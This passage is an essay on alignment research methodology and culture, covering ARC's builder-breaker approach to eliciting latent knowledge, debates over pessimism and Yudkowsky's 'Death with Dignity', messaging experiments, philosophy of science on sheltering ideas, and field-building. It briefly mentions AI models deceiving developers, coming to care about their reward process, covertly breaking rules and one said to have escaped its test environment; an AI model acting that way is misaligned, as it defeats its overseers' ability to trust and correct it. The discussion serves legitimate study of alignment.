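ARC has continued to share criticism of its own work. After leaving ARC, David Matolcsi (2025) set out problems with its newer plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, and also tried to explain why the plan seemed possible to him. ARC's website pointed readers to his posts. The original problem is still open, and in 2026 Anthropic cited it as an example of an alignment task where people struggle to judge success.

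### When a broken method might still work

A break shows that a method fails for some AI system that could conceivably exist. Developers need the method to work on the systems they build, which may never resemble the breaker's story. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training on easy questions, the first method in the ELK report, might work well on real networks, and they expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had broken. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave roughly even odds that theory would produce no big insights and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted people to pursue theory and empirical work at the same time.

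Demski relaxes the standard by letting the builder argue that a plan will probably work. Suppose the plan works if at least one of ten coins lands heads. The breaker says that they might all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. That may be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with a billion coins the builder could safely ignore the objection. The breaker can also argue that many similar counterexamples, each improbable, are together too likely to dismiss.

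Alex Turner, whom McLean also interviewed, objected in the comments that builders still concede too much. He argued that they accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose researchers reward an AI for approaching diamonds, and a breaker says the AI might come to care about the reward process instead. Turner thought people tend to conclude from this that simple reward training won't work. He would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions lead an AI to care about the reward process.

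Demski answered that the builder may run experiments. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it more than the ideal version. They still disagreed about how much an experiment on today's systems can reveal about much more capable ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, was on Turner's side of this question. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he doubted that ARC's mathematics would solve alignment, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trying things.

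Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that the field was trying too many of the wrong things. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He gave the example of Alice, who spends a few months on ELK, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He gets small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, but in Wentworth's opinion he has made no progress on anything that matters. Carol notices that tampering could make a failure undetectable, sees no way to start on that problem, and turns to something easier. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they do see ways to start.

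*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* explains why he cares so much about the hard cases. If developers can see problems and fix them by trial and error, people will probably survive anyway, so safety research matters most where trial and error fails.

The postmortem is a good example of criticism outside the game. Wentworth speculated about how researchers fool themselves, apologised for being unfair to them, and asked anyone who wanted to defend their work to do so under other posts. One later reviewer called it "armchair psychologizing" and thought much of what he complained about was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another found the account of Carol insightful.

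A commenter replied that Alice had given up too soon. The objections to ELK and debate describe how they could fail, but nobody has proved that no version can succeed. Even a proof might leave room for useful work. For example, computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method finds the shortest route through every set of cities, but fast methods exist for some restricted kinds of map. The commenter also pointed to papers that researchers would not have written if they had treated the objections as final. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers, and Stephen Casper and colleagues made models more robust by attacking their internal states during training.

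The commenter still wanted newcomers to learn the game, and praised Wentworth for teaching it. But they thought the skill the field lacked most was turning a breaker's story into an experiment on a real model.

The first round of the vault example would make a good experiment. Researchers could train a reporter on easy questions, using labels from people who see only what the camera shows. They could then test it on cases where they know the truth but the labelers would get it wrong. If the reporter gave the same wrong answers as the labelers, the human simulator would be a real problem for that model. If it answered correctly, the method would deserve more work, even if it could fail in the worst case.

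Wentworth's worry would remain, because a finding that one model is honest might not hold for later models. In *My research methodology*, Christiano argued that if a 2021 model can do some task, later models probably can too. This is reasonable to expect of abilities but much less safe to expect of honesty, because the breaker's stories depend on a model knowing things that people don't, and more capable models will know more such things.

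## Whether pessimism stops people from working on alignment

Christiano came back to run ARC even though he thinks it will probably miss its most ambitious goals. Evidently someone can expect to fail and still think the work is worth doing. But people in AI safety often complain that pessimism, especially Yudkowsky's, discourages others from trying.

People who complain about pessimism may be objecting to a low estimate of success, a discouraging way of stating it, or a decision to stop trying. None of these implies the next. A researcher who gives alignment a 2% chance of success can tell a student that his plan will probably fail and suggest which part to work on, or she can tell him that his plan is embarrassing and everyone is going to die. The student may respond to her estimate by giving up or by deciding that the problem needs him. To choose sensibly, he has to know how much his work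 could add and what else he could do with his time, and he can't learn either from the 2% figure.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Besides his technical reasons for expecting failure, he doubted that companies would act on a warning. He predicted that if researchers found signs inside a model that it was planning to deceive its developers, managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and their competitors were close behind. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested that people aim to fail with more dignity by making a real effort.

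Because of the date, readers were unsure how much of this Yudkowsky meant. According to a comment that he and Soares approved, only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. He was not telling people to stop working on alignment. In reply to an imagined question about whether dignity meant accepting death, he called the idea ridiculous because it would not improve anyone's chances of survival.

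Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity in log-odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so a project that doubles the odds earns one point of dignity, however bad they were to begin with.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after doubling | New chance | Gain in percentage points |
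|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Each doubling of the odds in the table earns the same dignity, but it adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival at 50% as at 1%. So if a year of research would double the odds in either case, a pessimist should expect it to achieve much less than an optimist would. That weakens the case for effort but doesn't destroy it, because with eight billion lives at stake, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would still save about 80 million lives on average.

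The case is stronger if other people contribute too. Seven doublings of the odds would take a 1% chance to 56%. The last doubling would add 17 percentage points, a gain that depends on the first six. Yudkowsky warned readers not to count on this. He expected a handful of projects to help a little, more bad news to arrive, and everyone to die.

Log-odds are also a poor guide to choosing between risky plans, as one reader pointed out. A plan that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a plan that guarantees a 0.5% chance. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone trying to maximise average dignity would pick the worse plan. The measure may help people stay motivated, but ordinary probabilities are better for making decisions.

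Yudkowsky's low estimate of the chance of survival seems to have reduced his own effort, though it didn't end it. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

### What readers said it did to them

The LessWrong user landfish agreed with the strategy but disliked the name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), landfish suggested "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player does this by looking for the few draws that could still win and planning around them. Landfish found this much more motivating than talk of dying, which brought to mind a terminally ill patient. Other people found Yudkowsky's version useful. One commenter explained that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero,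 people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified.

Some readers described worse effects. One said the dignity post had brought them to tears. Another wrote, under Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that they would never post their questions on LessWrong because Yudkowsky, or someone who had learned from him, would put them down. A third argued that people "stop proposing action plans" when a respected leader tells them their attempts are useless.

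The most detailed account came from a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* private. The main reason was the work of turning it into a post, followed by the fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. The student had also expected someone better known to write a better rebuttal, and was angry enough at Yudkowsky to worry about the tone.

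The student thought Yudkowsky was wrong about alignment and was starting a career in it anyway, so Yudkowsky's low estimate had not put them off. They held back only a criticism of a pessimist. Most of the other complaints in that discussion were also about condescension, which Yudkowsky could drop without raising his estimate.

The report most relevant to research is second-hand. Landfish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. Landfish was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was.

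Not everyone accepted that Yudkowsky was responsible. Yudkowsky suspected that anyone who wrote a list of objections to him and then hid it was also afraid of other readers. One commenter treated his scorn as another claim to check, and tried not to care whether he thought them a fool. Someone replied that most people do care, so anyone who wants more proposals has to take that into account. Another person said they would show a plan to Yudkowsky before anyone else, because he made so little effort to look professional that they could trust his reaction.

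All of these people chose to comment, so their comments don't show how common each reaction was. Readers who gave up on alignment probably didn't come back to say so, and those who were unaffected and kept working had little to report.

The same problem affects the evidence from people whom such warnings recruited. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that early warnings of mortal danger had moved everyone in AI safety to act, but suspected that people in the field were unusual in this. Anyone the warnings drove away is not in the field to be asked. Still, many people keep working with very little hope. One writer on the EA Forum joked that the researchers at an AI safety retreat fell into two groups, those who thought most AI safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was.

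The recruits may also have heard a different message. Yudkowsky has warned both that AI could kill everyone, which gives people a reason to act, and that nothing they do is likely to prevent it, which weakens that reason. People who argue about his effect on the field often don't say which warning they mean.

### MIRI's turn to public communication

MIRI moved away from technical research as its leaders lost hope in it. It began a new research push in 2017, but by December 2020 Soares judged that the push had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. In that update, MIRI announced that it would pursue policy, communications and research, with research likely to be the lowest priority.

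The reasons MIRI (2024) gave in its April newsletter were that its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find a way forward. MIRI continued to support some technical research.

Pessimism about technical research would not have been enough to justify MIRI's shift towards pursuing an international agreement. If its staff had been just as pessimistic about research but thought an agreement was even less likely, they would have had reason to stay with research. They compared two unlikely routes and moved towards the one that now looked better. The shift meant fewer technical proposals, but the staff were still working on the problem. They had also spent years on research before changing course, so their pessimism was partly a result of that work.

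One reader of MIRI's announcement was delighted, reasoning that if alignment research can't go faster, AI development has to go slower. The same reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment would be good at outreach. By 2025 the new work included a book and a publicity campaign, which MIRI (2025) described as unlike anything it had tried before.

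MIRI's staff wanted to be candid in public, partly because they think honesty is a good default and partly to get people to take the danger seriously. The new strategy therefore relies on alarming messages to move strangers to act, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One group read an illustrated text about the terrible effects of climate change, written in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

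All participants then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported, and whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and they could stop whenever they liked.

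The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group (94% credible interval 9.8% to 14.6%), more than any other approach. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, which averaged 5.2 trees per person across the study. Among people who initially doubted climate change, the gloomy message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies.

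In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, members of the research team suggested that planting a few trees may feel futile to someone who has just read about a catastrophe. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish it. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other approaches appeared to increase planting. Asking people to write a letter to a future generation also seemed to reduce planting, even though that task doesn't convey despair.

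Alignment researchers are in a different position from people who search for numbers in an online survey to get trees planted. One more tree makes almost no difference to the climate, but one more good researcher might matter in a field of about a thousand people. The gloomy climate message was also mostly about how bad things could get, not whether anything could be done, so it was closer to a warning about AI than to Yudkowsky's claim that the available plans won't work.

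People are bad at guessing these effects. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the messages' effects on tree planting any better than if they had assumed no effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later contest between messages, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, though major environmental agencies promote the tactic. Confident claims about whether talk of dignity motivates alignment researchers deserve caution too.

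### Experiments on AI risk

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Some read a frightening article about AI, some a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, and some an article that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

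Readers of both the frightening and the hopeful articles said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and talk about it. The differences were small, and people often don't do what they say they will. Johanna urged caution about the results, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that fear alone makes people turn away from the subject. Support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought it would work, which suggests that a message about danger should also mention something that might help.

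Trippenbach and colleagues got a less encouraging result for existential warnings. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so existential warnings could still have persuaded more people to act than no message would have. The researchers also work for campaigning and policy groups that want to know what to say to the public, not how to keep researchers working on alignment.

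Other recent studies measured opinions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% during a talk and discussion at Harvard. Attendees were self-selected, and there was no comparison group. Focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) responded well to a story that began with present harms such as lost jobs, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then turned to catastrophe.

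AI experts have taken part in such research too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly gave them different readings, including a vivid scenario by Aschenbrenner and a news article that left out existential risk, to see whether they reacted differently. These participants are closer to alignment researchers, but the study measured their immediate reactions, not how much work they did over the following year. None of these experiments shows whether hearing that alignment will probably fail makes researchers do less alignment work.

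### What false hope costs

Even if pessimistic talk reduces effort, some of the lost effort might have been useless or harmful. Yudkowsky thinks people who can't bear a low estimate often escape it by making a convenient assumption. For example, a researcher might assume that training won't produce deceptive models, that companies will share their safety methods, and that AI will advance slowly. If each assumption has an independent one-in-five chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of less than 1%. Yudkowsky would allow at most one such assumption. If unexpected good luck arrives, he expects it to help the people who kept working on the problem as it is.

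Misplaced optimism can also do damage. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that a lot of well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. If the method doesn't work in more capable models, the researchers who developed it may have hastened the arrival of a dangerous system while believing they were making it safer.

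Pessimism may also make people desperate enough to do harm. One commenter told landfish that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. A slogan that inspires a hundred people to look for solutions could therefore do more harm than good if it also convinces a few that they must try something drastic. Nobody can work out every way AI might still go well, as Magic players often can with the ways they might still win a game, so someone who gambles on the one chance they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. Landfish agreed that this was a legitimate worry, but thought rash people tended to be bad at carrying out their plans and that a shortage of good plans was the bigger problem.

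Yudkowsky also refused to cheer people up by lying to them. If well-meaning people exaggerate the chances of success, others can't rely on what they say or coordinate with them. A funder choosing between two research projects would be worse off if both teams had inflated their estimates to raise morale.

These are good reasons to state a low estimate plainly and to tell people when a particular plan won't work. They are much weaker reasons to tell people that no plan will work, because that claim is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. The EA Forum writer who joked about the retreat used this example to argue that researchers who see no way forward may still be close to one, though they may also be far from it. Soares expects nearly all current plans to fail but still wants people to pursue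 a hundred different ones. A pessimist can encourage people to try many plans in the same post as the bad news.

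## How long to protect a new idea from criticism

If researchers pursue a hundred plans, most of which will fail, they have to decide how long to keep working on each one after somebody finds a problem with it. Nearly every new idea has problems at first, so researchers who give up at the first objection will lose some sound ideas. But if they never give up, they may spend a career on an unsound one.

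At a 1965 conference in London, philosophers of science argued about how long to protect a new idea from criticism. They developed their arguments in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Imre Lakatos and Alan Musgrave. The main disagreement was between Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Karl Popper, who held that science advances when people make bold guesses and try to refute them. Lakatos looked for a position between the two.

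### Kuhn and Popper

Kuhn thought that scientists in an established field rarely question its basic theory. They use the theory to solve puzzles, and when a solution fails, their colleagues blame the scientist, not the theory. Kuhn called this normal science. He thought a field becomes a science when its members stop arguing about fundamentals, and that they start again only in a crisis, for example when the best people repeatedly fail to solve a puzzle. Taking the theory for granted lets them study nature in far more detail, and eventually they find where the theory seriously fails.

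Popper agreed that such scientists exist, but he felt sorry for them. He thought they had been badly taught, and he saw their growing numbers as "a danger to science and, indeed, to our civilization". He also disputed Kuhn's history, saying that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity and that the constant discussion between their supporters had been fruitful.

Popper and Kuhn disagreed less than this suggests. Popper believed that science needs some dogmatic people, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. Kuhn meant his advice only for mature fields. He thought people in what he called proto-sciences, such as chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century, needed to criticise constantly and keep making fresh starts. A field matures when it has a theory that makes successful predictions, explains why they succeed,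 and suggests how to improve them.

Alignment research probably doesn't meet that standard. Researchers can measure how often a model covertly breaks rules, and can sometimes reduce the rate, but they have no accepted theory for predicting whether the improvement will last in a much more capable model. Anyone who cites Kuhn to argue that alignment researchers should stop debating foundations and get on with the work therefore misreads him. He warned social scientists against this, saying that they could not turn their field into a mature science by first legislating agreement on fundamentals.

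### Lakatos and the whole-number atoms

Lakatos thought people should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories built around the same central ideas. Its supporters protect those ideas and adjust everything else. For instance, when a planet's motion seemed to contradict Newton's laws, Newtonians kept the laws and looked for a mistake in the observations or in their other assumptions.

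Lakatos added a test, without which this approach would let people avoid ever admitting a mistake. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives his favourite examples of each. Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet, and it came back when and where he said it would. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and when it happened in Russia instead, they explained away the failed prediction.

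A new programme may need years to produce its first surprising prediction. Lakatos therefore wanted it "sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival", provided that it would count as progress if the rival didn't exist.

One of his main cases is William Prout, a physician who proposed in 1815 that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number, counting hydrogen as 1. Many measured weights were not whole numbers, including chlorine's, which was measured at about 35.5, though Prout insisted on 36. His followers blamed impure samples and worked to improve the methods chemists used to purify them.

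They had some success, but the awkward numbers remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, whose measurements were very precise, concluded that Prout's theory had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, replied that Stas's experiments might be perfectly exact and still reflect some imperfection in the method. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. This was a good guess, but the theories he built on it predicted nothing new that turned out to be true.

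Ernest Rutherford's school found the answer after 1910. Atoms of one element can differ in weight but behave identically in every chemical reaction, so chemists could not have separated them by chemical means. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so the average is about 35.5. Stas had measured this average correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Prout was only partly right, since atoms also contain neutrons, but his idea had become a central part of atomic theory.

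A young chemist deciding in 1890 whether to join Prout's programme would have had good reason to work on something else, even though Lakatos concluded that there was never a rational reason to abandon it. The programme was 75 years old, its oldest problem was unsolved, and its latest big idea had failed. By Lakatos's own test, it looked as if it was degenerating.

Her leaving may not have done any harm either. Lakatos says the decisive step was a side-result of a distant line of research, and that without it Prout's followers never thought of separating elements by physical means such as powerful centrifuges. People needed to remember Prout's idea, but they may not have needed to work on it for the whole century.

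Lakatos also chose a case that ended well. To learn whether sheltering ideas is a good policy, we would need to count the programmes that failed despite being defended just as stubbornly. He admits that he tidied up the history as well. In his main account, Prout knew about the measurements that didn't fit his theory and explained them, but Lakatos says in a footnote that the real Prout denied there were any.

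### The missing time limit

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, pointed out that the test is of little use without a deadline, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. But any deadline faces the same objection Lakatos had made to people who reject theories too quickly: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Kuhn similarly complained that Lakatos needed to give scientists criteria they could use at the time.

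Lakatos accepted that people can often recognise an experiment as decisive only decades later. He thought a research programme had lost once its supporters had made a sustained effort to recover and failed, and a rival could explain everything it had explained and more. He did not say how long that effort had to last.

Lakatos's own judgement shows how hard this is. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, published an argument that the research programme explaining differences between groups' average IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Its rivals explained the differences by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

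Kuhn thought that scientists didn't need an agreed deadline for giving up on a theory. Most people who decide that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong, he said, so if everyone decided this at once, nobody would be left to rescue it. But if nobody ever decided it, nobody would look for a replacement. He therefore wanted scientists to differ in how much failure they would tolerate, so that some would keep working on the theory while others looked for alternatives.

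### Zollman's model of a group that gives up too soon

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how a group of scientists might learn. He found that the group can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. He extended the model in 2010.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains this with an example about doctors. The doctors all know that an old drug cures 50% of patients. A new drug cures 50.1%, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random opinions. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her opinion using the rules of probability.

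Doctors who use the old drug learn nothing about the new one, so if they all choose the old drug, they never discover their mistake.

Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose five of ten doctors start out with the new drug, each between 50% and 59% confident that its cure rate is 50.1% rather than 49.9%. Together they treat 5,000 patients and should expect about 2,505 cures. They have roughly a 6% chance of getting 2,450 or fewer. A result of 2,450 cuts the odds in favour of the new drug by a third, which is enough to push all five below 50%. If all ten doctors share their results, these five give up the better drug at once, and the other five already preferred the old one.

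Now suppose the doctors sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. A doctor in a part of the ring where the results happen to be good will keep using the new drug. Her neighbours see her results and may switch back to it in later rounds, and their neighbours may follow. The doctors take longer to agree this way, but they are more likely to agree on the better drug.

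In the 2010 model, Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect. Doctors who start with more extreme opinions need more bad results to change their minds, so some of them keep testing the new drug through a run of bad luck. But he warned against combining stubbornness with isolation. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he wrote that "both together make the diversity too stable", and that the group then does worse than with either alone.

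Unlike many stubborn people, Zollman's stubborn doctors keep running tests, report the bad results along with the good, and change their minds when enough evidence comes in. A researcher who defends an idea for years without testing it gives her colleagues none of these benefits.

### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug cured 51% of patients, and it had vanished by 52.5%.

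| Cure rate of the new drug | Chance that it cures fewer than half of 1,000 patients | Cures lost per 1,000 patients if doctors drop it |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 1 |
| 51% | 25% | 10 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 25 |

Unlucky results seldom hide the new drug's advantage when it is clearly better, but they easily mislead the group when the two drugs are almost the same. In that case, choosing the wrong drug does very little harm. The model therefore gives the strongest reason for sharing less in the cases where a mistake does the least harm.

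Larger groups gained even less from the ring. With 100 doctors and a cure rate of 50.1%, doctors who shared everything settled on the better drug in 99.12% of runs, and doctors in a ring did so in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for those who shared everything. The ring also helped less when the doctors treated more patients per round, since larger batches of data are less likely to be misleading.

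Rosenstock and colleagues also looked at a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which people sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better than full sharing when people did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. A group that keeps some people testing unpopular ideas may not need to withhold results from anyone.

Alignment has some of the features that make isolation useful in these models. Few people work on any one method, they have little data, and they find it hard to tell which methods are better. Two methods may also look equally good on today's AI models but perform very differently on later ones, so choosing the wrong one could do far more harm than losing one cure in a thousand. But the doctors can count cures, while alignment researchers often can't agree on what would count as success. The doctors also share only results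 and never criticise each other, so the models don't show what happens when someone finds a flaw in an argument. They support continuing to test an idea after a disappointing experiment, but they give no reason to withhold objections to it.

### Butterfly ideas

LessWrong users have an informal version of Lakatos's shelter. Elizabeth, who writes the blog *Aceso Under Glass*, describes it in *Butterfly Ideas*. Elizabeth's friends enjoy attacking each other's arguments, and have sometimes destroyed an idea before anyone had worked out what it was. Elizabeth compares this to showing a friend a butterfly to demonstrate flight, only for the friend to crush it and point to the body as proof that butterflies can't fly.

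The remedy is to say that something is a butterfly idea before describing it. Friends then know that the speaker wants help developing it, and they can explore it without seeming to agree with it or promising to act on it.

In Elizabeth's main example, the critic was right. A friend suggested something that would have required a lot from Elizabeth. When Elizabeth began to argue, the friend said to stop ruining their dreams. They then talked at length about the friend's goals and how each of them read the evidence. Within a week all of Elizabeth's objections had proved correct, and they dropped the plan. Elizabeth still valued the conversation for what it revealed about the friend, but said it had taken a lot of effort and would not have been worth it for someone less close.

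That seriously limits the method, and Elizabeth almost never discusses butterfly ideas in public, or even in large group chats. People there tend to read without paying full attention and reply to a simplified version of what was written. A commenter suggested an online group for nurturing early ideas, and someone replied that distracted people are bad at this and that people are easily distracted in groups.

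Other commenters connected the post with "babble and prune", a LessWrong name for producing many ideas without judging them and discarding the bad ones later. In the brainstorming experiments, groups told to debate and criticise produced at least as many ideas as groups told not to, which weakens the case for separating the two stages. That case is probably strongest for someone who would otherwise say nothing. A listener can ask whether the speaker wants criticism yet and, if not, arrange to raise objections later in the week.

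*The direction I'd like to see LW moving in as a community*, another LessWrong post, proposes something similar for the whole site. New ideas are easier to criticise than old ones, because nobody has yet found the right words for them or collected the evidence. Newcomers are also more easily put off. The ideas that survive will therefore tend to belong to people who don't listen to criticism. The post recommends "baby criticism", in which readers assume a post contains something good, ask what it predicts, and focus on the parts that seem right but vague.

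The first reply pointed out that this would also protect cranks from criticism. It suggested that authors state how sure they are, on a scale from thinking aloud to welcoming nitpicks, so that readers could adjust their comments. However, a crank may also be very sure.

LessWrong users have also started threads that ask for half-formed or even crazy AI safety ideas. In one, the organiser asked people to be supportive and to downvote only spam and trolling. Most replies were about whether the site should make people explain their downvotes. The organiser contributed most of the ideas about AI, including graphics chips that could run a model but not connect it to the internet. Nobody in the discussion developed these ideas, and research that grew out of such threads is hard to find.

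The Alignment Research Center's contest did much better, probably because it offered prizes for work on a precise problem, whereas an open invitation protects people from criticism but gives them nothing specific to work on.

### A promising result and a known counterexample

In a hypothetical case, a researcher wants to detect when a language model is lying. She trains a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, on true and false statements about geography. Without further training, the probe catches 40 of 50 lies about medicine.

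Then a colleague finds a counterexample. The probe labels the model honest when the model repeats a popular misconception, even though its other answers show it knows the claim is false. The probe may have learned to recognise what people believe instead of what the model knows, which is the problem the breaker raised about the diamond in the vault.

The colleague should tell her at once and may publish. Shelter, in Lakatos's sense, means that she may keep working on the idea, but others don't have to pretend it has no faults. She could have asked for gentler treatment when she first mentioned it to a friend, but now that she is reporting a success rate, readers need to know when the probe fails.

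Her central idea is that the model represents what is true somewhere a probe can find it. The counterexample shows that this probe fails, but it doesn't refute the idea. She could reply that the probe works except where people are mistaken, but she needs it most in those cases, and the reply yields no new prediction. She would do better to retrain the probe on misconceptions about geography and predict that it will then detect when the model repeats misconceptions about law. If it does, she will have learned something that neither she nor her colleague knew.

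She also needs more data. With only 50 lies, the probe's true success rate on lies like these could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. As with the doctors, a larger test now would make the outcome less likely to depend on a lucky or unlucky batch.

Feyerabend's objection applies to any deadline she sets. If she allows herself six months and two predictions, reaching that limit doesn't make the idea false. But she is deciding how to spend her time, and Lakatos said that to reject a programme is to decide to stop working on it. She can do that without claiming to have refuted it. How long she should allow depends partly on who else is working on the idea. If five other teams are testing similar probes, she can leave early because they will keep producing evidence. If she is the only one, it would be worth asking another team to repeat the decisive test before she stops.

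No company should rely on the probe in the meantime. If both predictions fail, she should publish the data and the counterexample so that someone with a better way of reading a model's internal activity can try again.

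## When strategy and field-building displace research

A researcher who gives up on an idea could spend the next few years recruiting and training other researchers instead of starting another experiment, and some of the field's main funders and career advisers would encourage that choice.

Their main reason is the multiplier argument. A researcher who takes a little time off to persuade an equally talented friend to join her contributes almost two research careers instead of one. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, notes that the gain depends on how good her own research would have been and how easily she can persuade people. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, making grants for what it calls capacity-building.

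The argument has no obvious stopping point, because it also implies that the friend should recruit two more people before starting any research, and that each of those people should do the same.

### The meta trap

Peter Wildeford warned effective altruists about this in 2015, calling it the "meta trap". He donated to organisations that promote effective altruism, but he worried that the movement could grow well while doing little to help anyone. At college he had joked about starting a Club Club, whose members would meet only to discuss how to recruit more members. A student group could end up like this if it told its recruits that the best thing they could do was start more student groups.

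Recruiting also takes several steps to produce the results recruiters want. Wildeford had funded a version of a plan to pay someone to find mentors for new student groups. The mentors would help the groups, the groups would recruit students, and the students would graduate and give money to good charities. If each of a plan's five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 33% chance. It may still be the best option, because a success could outweigh many failures, but Wildeford thought plans with more steps deserved more scrutiny.

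In a 2016 follow-up post, someone who coordinated local effective altruism groups was less worried about Club Club, since nearly every chain of organisations ends with one that does direct work. The author was more concerned that people would overestimate how much the chain achieves.

One cause is double-counted credit. Suppose Alice hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop, gets career advice and signs two donation pledges. Each of the five organisations may correctly believe that she would not have changed her plans without it. If each spent $1,000 and Alice does an extra $2,000 worth of good, each can report producing $2,000 of good for $1,000, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce it.

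Another cause is that people work towards whatever they count. A local group that counts pledges might attract students with free food and press them to sign, and many would soon drop out. Averages can also mislead donors, because an organisation that runs several activities will usually have funded the best ones already, so the next dollar achieves less than the average dollar. It is hard to know how many people would have joined through word of mouth if nobody had recruited them.

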